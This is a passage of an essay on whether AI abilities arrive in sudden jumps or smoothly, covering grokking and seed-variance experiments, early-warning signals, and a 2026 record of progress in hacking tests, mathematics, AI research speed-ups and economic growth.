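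According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have also found sharp changes in graded metrics, in the loss on single examples and in the models' internal workings.

### The word "emergence"

Krakauer and colleagues, who study complex systems, object to how AI researchers use the word "emergent". In physics, a property is emergent if it allows a shorter description that still predicts what the system will do. For example, an engineer can predict how water flows through a pipe from its pressure and volume, without following each molecule. Such a description can work without any sudden change, and a sudden rise in a test score isn't enough to show that one exists.

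They would call an ability emergent only if the model has also formed a new and more compact internal representation of the task. They think most of what AI researchers call emergence is better described as learning. This doesn't count against the threshold view, which depends on whether jumps occur, whatever they are called. But it is a good reason to look for what changes inside a model.

### Delayed generalisation

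One of the clearest examples comes from tiny models that learn arithmetic. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small network to divide in a system of 97 numbers, where counting starts again from zero after 96. The network saw half of all possible problems and got nearly all of these right in fewer than 1,000 training steps, apparently by memorising them. On the other half, it made hardly any progress for 100,000 steps and took almost a million to get nearly all of them right.

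They called this delayed success "grokking". Their best-known graph makes it look more sudden than it was, because each equal distance along the horizontal axis stands for ten times as many training steps as the one before. The steep rise at the end covers about nine-tenths of the training. The delay also depended on the amount of data. Near the smallest amount that worked, removing 1 percent of the data made the network take 40 to 50 percent longer to succeed.

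Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside a similar network that adds numbers in a system of 113. The network learns to treat each number as a rotation around a circle, much as people add hours on a clock. Training went through three phases, which they measured in epochs, or passes through the training data:

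| Epochs | Inside the network | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training problems | Right on those problems, wrong on new ones |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The rotation method gradually takes shape | No visible change |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers fade away | Accuracy on new problems rises to nearly 100 percent |

Nanda and colleagues tracked the hidden progress by removing the parts of the network's output that depended on the rotation method and measuring how much worse the network did on the training problems. This drop in performance grew steadily throughout the second phase. Training included a penalty on large parameters, which favoured the rotation method because it needs smaller parameters than memorising does. Without this penalty or something similar, the network never learned to solve new problems.

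A model's behaviour can change suddenly even if the cause grows steadily, because the model gives whichever answer has the highest internal score. Suppose the right answer's score starts at zero and rises by one point a day, while the highest-scoring wrong answer stays between 9.5 and 10.5, depending on the question. The model gets every question wrong on day nine and every question right on day eleven.

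This result supports both sides. The mechanism grew smoothly, as the smooth view would suggest, but anyone who watched only the answers would have had no warning of the jump. The hidden measure couldn't have been used to forecast it either, because calculating that measure required knowing which rotations the finished network would use. Nanda and colleagues say they had no way to predict when the jump would come.

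### Training the same model again

A model starts training with random parameters, which are determined by a number called the seed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten versions of each of five Pythia models that differed only in the seed. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence by repeating what had followed the last item when it appeared earlier. All ten versions of each model with at least 160 million parameters learned to do this. Some versions of the smaller models never did, and the rest learned it at widely different points in training.

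When a version did learn the task, the probability it assigned to the right answer jumped between one saved copy and the next, usually 1,000 steps apart in a training run of 143,000. The cause was a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a model uses. Baherwani and colleagues transferred attention patterns from the copy saved just after the jump to the one saved just before it, and this recovered most of the ability.

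In this case, a missing piece did hold back a skill. A different type of network learned the right pattern about ten times as well on one artificial task, so a new design might make many skills that depend on attention appear earlier. That would be the kind of shared cause the threshold view requires, but a single artificial task is weak evidence for it.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models of each size, using different random seeds, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. As the models got bigger, the share that succeeded rose gradually.

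This can make a gradual change look like a jump. Suppose models of five increasing sizes have a 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent chance of learning a skill. Across hundreds of models of each size, the share that learn it rises in a straight line. But a company that trains one model of each size might see two failures followed by three successes, and conclude that models need to reach the third size to learn the skill. If two companies each train a model of the middle size, there is a 50 percent chance that one model learns the skill and the other doesn't.

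Zhao and colleagues did find one sharp threshold. No model with fewer than three layers could do the longer sums, but some with three layers could. This minimum was well below the size at which most models succeeded, so a developer who trained only one model of each size would probably have overestimated it.

The two groups remained when the team used graded metrics, which is evidence that such metrics don't always remove jumps. They also appeared in a real language model. The team scrambled the last layers of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, and retrained it with 80 different seeds. Some versions with half a billion parameters then scored almost zero on a multiple-choice exam, while others scored at least 25 percent, the level expected from guessing. Versions with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored about 25 percent. Much of this jump came from learning to answer with one of the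 listed options, so it is weak evidence about sudden gains in knowledge or reasoning.

The 80 versions didn't split into two groups on training loss. *PolyPythias* (2025), which compared fifty training runs of Pythia models, likewise found that the seed had little effect on overall language modelling. A single skill can therefore depend heavily on luck even when overall performance hardly does.

### Many jumps in one smooth curve

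Michaud and colleagues explain how sudden learning and smooth loss can go together. In their theory, a model learns separate skills, each of them all at once, starting with those it needs most often. If the skill in k-th place is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(a+1), then after n skills the loss that the model could still remove is proportional to

1/n^a

This is a power law like the one for real models. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size, so the loss falls smoothly as the model grows.

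They tested the theory on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks and an exponent of 0.4. With those numbers, the most common subtask makes up about a third of the examples, and the hundredth most common makes up about one in 1,800. The networks learned each subtask fairly suddenly, but at different times, and the average loss fell smoothly.

When Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens of real text across the Pythia models, most tokens improved at several model sizes, and only some dropped sharply at one. This is probably because predicting most words takes several skills. More recent work cited in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) sorts examples into groups and finds breakthroughs that don't show up in the average.

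These experiments support Yudkowsky's premise that complex systems contain thresholds, but average performance across skills still jumps only if many skills appear at once or one skill counts for much of the average. The small models in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) did show simultaneous jumps in several graded measures, including vocabulary and word length. These were changes in basic writing, and there is no comparable result for advanced abilities.

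A smooth loss curve is less reassuring about dangerous skills, because average loss weights each skill by how often text requires it, not by how much it matters. Suppose a model needs to know how to design a virus for only one token in a million, and learning this lowers the loss on those tokens by 5. The average loss falls by 0.000005, which nobody would notice.

A smooth fall in loss is also a poor predictor of ordinary test scores. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18. Some of the others showed sudden breakthroughs. On the rest, scores fell as models grew, went up and down, were noisy or showed no trend. A forecast for a single skill can therefore fail even when the skill has no threshold.

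### Seeing a jump coming

Forecasters have tried to predict the abilities of large models from small ones. In 2024 Charlie Snell and three colleagues gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear at a smaller size than usual. In some cases, this allowed them to predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability without the extra training. However, new models are often trained with more than four times the computing power of their predecessors, which is beyond this range. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes predicting performance on particular tasks as a challenge.

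Other studies look for warnings during a single training run. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) measures how much the order of two training steps matters. When training is slow, this measure rises sharply within the first 3 to 5 percent of the run, long before the model can solve new problems. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) gets about 12,000 steps of warning from a different measure, though that measure accounts for only about half of the variation in timing.

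A warning sign is useful only if it rarely appears when no jump is coming, and few studies had checked this. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, checked it for a simple skill called induction. A model that has read the name "Ada Lovelace" uses induction to predict "Lovelace" the next time it sees "Ada". Part of the model must first learn to track which word came just before each word. Howe used the emergence of this ability as the warning sign.

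In 30 small models that differed only in the random seed, the jump came after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. The alarm typically went off 975 steps before the jump, and models with later alarms jumped later. Training loss predicted the order in which the models jumped equally well, but only about 50 steps ahead, when the jump had practically begun. Howe then fixed the forecasting rule before testing it on new models with different settings. Across three such tests, 24 of 25 jumps fell within the predicted range.

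Howe had to change the rule before the third test because halving the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, more than doubled the time between the alarm and the jump. Under the revised rule, the jump comes at about 1.19 times the step number of the alarm, so an alarm at step 5,000 would put the jump at around step 5,950.

Howe also tried to make the alarm fail. In an artificial language where keeping track of the previous word was useful for another reason, the alarm went off in all ten models that had no opportunity to learn induction. Combining it with an early sign in the model's behaviour removed these false alarms. A more general measure, which didn't require knowing how the skill works, seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning in an earlier grokking experiment but failed on new models. The other general measures may need equally tough tests before anyone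 relies on them.

If Howe's rule held for a large model, developers would get about 16 days of warning for a skill that appeared on day 100 of training, enough to pause and run tests, and only about eight for one that appeared on day 50. But Howe points out that companies train each of their largest models only once, so they can't calibrate an alarm on 30 copies or check it on models that can't learn the skill. They also need to know what to look for, and nobody has found such an early sign for most dangerous skills.

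## The record of AI progress up to December 2026

The leading AI companies release new models every few months. If the threshold view is right, some release should eventually perform far above the trend set by earlier ones.

### General ability

Epoch AI's study of reasoning models used four measures: its own capability index, METR's time horizon, a combined score from several mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a programming test in which models get only five attempts and no outside tools. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results and checked how well they predicted the next six months of results. On the first three measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models, with a step up between them, predicted best. On WeirdML, a single straight line did.

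Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines, so progress may have sped up around 2024 without a step. The speed-up may also be narrower than it looks, because the measures that show it consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

Time horizons show the pace model by model. The newsletter Understanding AI gives METR's estimates for several leading models. Dividing the months between releases by the number of doublings gives the last column:

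| Model | Released | Time horizon | Months per doubling since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 2 |

Anthropic's Opus 4.6 doubled the record time horizon in two months. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that the horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, so the model brought about four and a half months of progress in two, a discontinuity of about two and a half months. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt recalls good arguments that bigger training runs might raise the horizon to eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached three hours that month, and Greenblatt concluded that progress had become somewhat faster without any very large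 jumps.

These estimates are too rough to reveal a jump of a few months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra, who now works at METR, gives the 95 percent range for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. The two ends are 3.6 doublings apart, or about 16 months of progress at the 2025 pace. METR had nearly run out of tasks long enough to test the best models, so it added much longer ones in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

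Scores rose more steeply on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. At launch, people could solve all of its puzzles, while leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, according to ARC Prize, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models. We can't convert this gain into years of past progress, because a new test has no past trend. We also can't tell from two scores eight months apart whether the rise was sudden or fast but continuous.

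### Claude Mythos Preview

The best candidate for a jump in a single release is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which came out in April 2026. Anthropic considered the model so good at hacking that the company launched a programme to secure important software and gave the model to the participating organisations.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking tests into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90 percent range: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Seven months is a large lead in this field, but AI Impacts counts a jump as a moderate discontinuity only if it is at least ten years ahead of the trend, which is about seventeen times as long.

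Most of these tests measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw in software. It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Among 21 large organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million worth of free use to people looking for flaws, so earlier models might have found many of the same ones with the same funding. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in that code and raised four false alarms.

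The model's lead in general ability is also disputed. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cites outside estimates that put it on trend on Epoch AI's index. On Anthropic's version of the index, the model represented about six months of progress in two, a discontinuity of four months. A commenter replied that both figures come from the same Anthropic data, so the disagreement is partly about how to convert one scale into the other. METR's time horizon couldn't settle the matter because METR's longest task at the time took people 30 hours, and Todd guessed that the model's horizon was about 40.

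Todd thought the lead was most likely a fluke or the result of an unusually large training run. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's previous best model, which suggests it was about five times the size. A company can't increase the size of its models fivefold every few months, so a lead gained this way may shrink as other models catch up.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that by November, one could still argue from public models alone for a single jump at Mythos and an unchanged pace otherwise. With Anthropic's unreleased models included, however, the pace itself had increased. Outsiders could therefore see a jump where the company's own researchers saw faster but continuous progress, as Ord had suggested might happen.

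### Software flaws and algorithms

Test scores measure what AI could do, while counts of discoveries measure what people and AI have done. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* follows 22 series of discoveries up to August 2026. The clearest rise is in software flaws. Taking 2025 as the normal rate and subtracting the time that passed gives these discontinuities:

| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 | Discontinuity |
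|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 5.9 years |
| curl | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 3.5 years |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 1.0 year |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 0.9 years |

None reaches ten years, and the two largest figures depend on very small counts from a single year. Attackers' use of flaws also grew less than the discovery of them. One company that tracks flaws found that reports grew by 45 percent in the first half of 2026, while the number of flaws that attackers were known to use grew by 10 percent.

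METR found no clear acceleration in any of its seven data series on algorithmic progress. The chess program Stockfish has steadily gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013. Its developers credit a language model with only one change, which made the program 0.6 percent faster. Nobody has beaten the record in a well-known text-compression contest since October 2023.

METR calls this a puzzle, because AI had set records on several individual optimisation problems. People may have spent far more on finding flaws, AI may be worse at optimisation, or companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret. Whatever the reason, by August 2026 AI had greatly increased the number of flaws found but hardly changed the pace of discoveries in optimisation, even though a computer can check the results in both fields. This is some evidence against the argument that one general ability would lead to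 advances in many fields at about the same time.

### Open problems in mathematics

In August, METR found only weak evidence of faster progress on famous problems in mathematics. AI had helped solve three problems from five well-known lists that year.

That count was soon out of date. On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000. It fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 percent. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers.

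djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, mathematicians and AI resolved 32 in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Those years make up 34, so if people solved at most 31 of the problems in that time, the discontinuity is at least

32 / (31 / 34) − 0.5 ≈ 34.6 years

By AI Impacts' cut-offs, this is a moderate discontinuity.

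The result depends heavily on the choice of trend. Before 2026, the record for a single year was four problems. At that pace, 32 problems would take eight years, and the discontinuity would be seven and a half years, which is below the cut-off. The long-run average is the fairer comparison, because the record comes from one exceptional year.

The 32 results also came one after another, about one every six days on average, and each was worth only about a year of progress at the old pace. This looks more like a change of slope, from less than one problem a year to more than sixty, than a change of level. But some results did reach the public all at once. OpenAI's papers of 6 October covered 90 problems from a list of 500 that AI models had ranked as the most important. When a company saves up its results and publishes them on one day, the public can see a jump even if the underlying progress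 was a steep slope.

Another weakness is that djbinder chose the metric after the wave had begun. Still, the number of famous problems solved is an obvious choice, and METR had used similar lists in August. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's over the past decade, so the wave doesn't consist mainly of easy counterexamples.

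Few mathematicians seem to have expected so many solutions. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects their responses to the October papers. Tim Santens had regarded one of the results as "complete science fiction", and Roman Sauer was stunned to see an idea from his own work used in the solutions to two unrelated problems. Some people did expect a large number of solutions. In August the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki predicted that AI would settle about 99 percent of current open questions by the end of the year, which was far too high.

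A count of famous open problems solved by AI has a built-in threshold. The best mathematicians have tried these problems and failed, so an AI slightly worse than them will solve almost none, however quickly it is improving. Its progress shows up in the count only when it passes them. In mid-2025, AI models could match the best school pupils at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an enormous improvement that added nothing to the count. Aeroplanes likewise became faster for sixteen years before they affected the transatlantic record. The wave of mathematical results is therefore compatible with fairly smooth progress in the underlying ability. Human help also can't smooth out this kind of jump, since people were already stuck on these problems.

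### AI Impacts' condition

AI Impacts' condition for expecting more jumps in AI was a recent jump on a metric that people had been trying to improve. The mathematics results roughly meet this condition, because mathematicians had worked on many of the problems for generations and AI companies had spent years training their models in mathematics.

But the discontinuity is in mathematics. On the measures AI developers use for their models, such as capability indices, time horizons and hacking tests, the leads amounted to months. So there is now more reason to expect jumps in what AI achieves, especially where it is about to overtake the best people and a computer can check the results. The case for jumps in ability itself has strengthened much less.

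Even for achievements, one moderate discontinuity shouldn't change the estimate very much, since about half of AI Impacts' historical trends contained at least one.

### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI is starting to improve itself, progress should speed up at the companies with the best models. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic looking for such a speedup. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The staff wouldn't have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

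The main public evidence is Anthropic's capability index, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. In one year, the index rose as much as it would have in nearly two years at the earlier pace, a discontinuity of about 0.9 years. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help other developers.

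Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the overall pace requires AI to speed up researchers by much more than two:

1. If AI speeds up only the algorithms and not the growth in computing power, the algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter about equally, researchers must work faster by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
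3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about twelve times as fast. Firmer measurements give smaller figures, though they measure different things. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or Anthropic's newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the final result of those with Opus 4.6, so on this one task they were 1.8 times as fast as people who already had a good AI. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred that Anthropic's coding tools had more than doubled each researcher's output, based on the company's report that it was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, but others at METR disagree.

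If Cotra is right, the gap between a tenfold effect on researchers and a twofold effect on progress supports Ngo's idea of gap-filling. METR found that AI couldn't yet make very important contributions to the central parts of model training on its own. The speed of progress still depends heavily on people and experiments, so even a large gain in AI's abilities has a limited effect on overall progress.

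METR's figures nonetheless surprised the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret them as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4 percent. They now expect AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down.

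They had underestimated how steep the trend was. In the spring, Todd had estimated that AI was raising the overall pace of AI progress about 1.2 times. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in roughly half a year is very fast, but the smooth view predicts this kind of build-up before any runaway growth. Cotra likewise underestimated the growth in time horizons. In January 2026 she expected the record to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too low.

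### Tests and real work

Naam thinks these forecasts rely too heavily on tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses data that OpenAI and Google published about AI's work inside their companies. At an 80 percent success rate, time horizons derived from test scores were 33 times as long as those in real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google.

A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at four months per doubling, real work would be about 20 months behind the tests. A constant delay of that size wouldn't make progress any slower or smoother, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than in the forecasts. His data provide little evidence about Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable figures and may be further ahead.

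Other evidence also suggests that AI is weaker at work that a computer can't easily check. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

This weakness is consistent with both views. For now, people supply the missing judgement and overall progress stays gradual. But good judgement could also be the sort of missing piece Yudkowsky has in mind. If a future model acquired it suddenly, it could make use of abilities that AI already has. Steady progress on programming and mathematics tests would give little warning of this.

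### World output

It is too early to judge Christiano's test, which is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Axios reported in November that the United States, where the leading AI companies are based, grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, an economy doubles in about sixteen and a half years. Yudkowsky would have taken a year of 10 percent growth due to AI as an early sign that Christiano was right, but there has not been one.

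Fast AI progress makes Christiano's prediction harder to fulfil. If world output first doubles in a single year in 2031, his prediction requires it to have doubled between the start of 2027 and the end of 2030. If growth stayed at 4 percent a year in 2027 and 2028, output would have to grow by 36 percent a year in 2029 and 2030.

AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than the economy. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of this apparent acceleration comes from adding together companies that grow at different rates. Suppose one company earns £90 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns £10 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither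 company's growth rate has changed.

The surge of results in mathematics hasn't affected the economy either. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expected some to follow once people understand the ideas. So far the economic record fits the views of Christiano, Yudkowsky, and Narayanan and Kapoor about equally well, since all of them allowed for ordinary growth at this stage.

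### The forecasts of 2021

The bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad has a clearer result. In early 2022 Christiano and Yudkowsky finalized their forecasts on whether an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal under its time limits in any year up to 2025. Christiano gave this less than an 8 percent chance and Yudkowsky more than 16 percent. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both scored high enough for a gold medal.

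If we take the figures as 8 and 16 percent, the result doubles the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's model. Someone who had thought the two men's models equally likely to be right should now give Yudkowsky's a probability of about 67 percent. If no AI had won gold by 2025, the odds would have moved towards Christiano by only about a tenth, because both men expected that outcome.

The result is better evidence about the speed of progress than about thresholds. Google DeepMind's programs had missed gold by one point a year earlier, so the medal was not a large jump. Christiano had also given an AI only a 4 percent chance of solving the hardest problem, and in 2025 both models solved five of the six problems and failed on the last. He underestimated how fast AI would improve, as Cotra and the AI Futures Project did later.

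Yudkowsky and Ngo both expected AI to succeed in mathematics, but Yudkowsky expected narrow AI to stall below the human range in research, while Ngo expected it to pass through that range. AI went from matching the best school pupils in mathematics to proving the Riemann hypothesis in about 16 months. This supports Ngo if today's models count as narrow. Yudkowsky could answer that they don't, or that mathematics needs less deep thought than other sciences.

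Yudkowsky was right that GPT-4 wouldn't start writing correct scientific papers. His doubts about GPT-5 applied to a larger model of the same design. The actual GPT-5 doesn't test them, because OpenAI had by then begun training models to reason. OpenAI released its hundreds of mathematics papers three and a half years after GPT-4.
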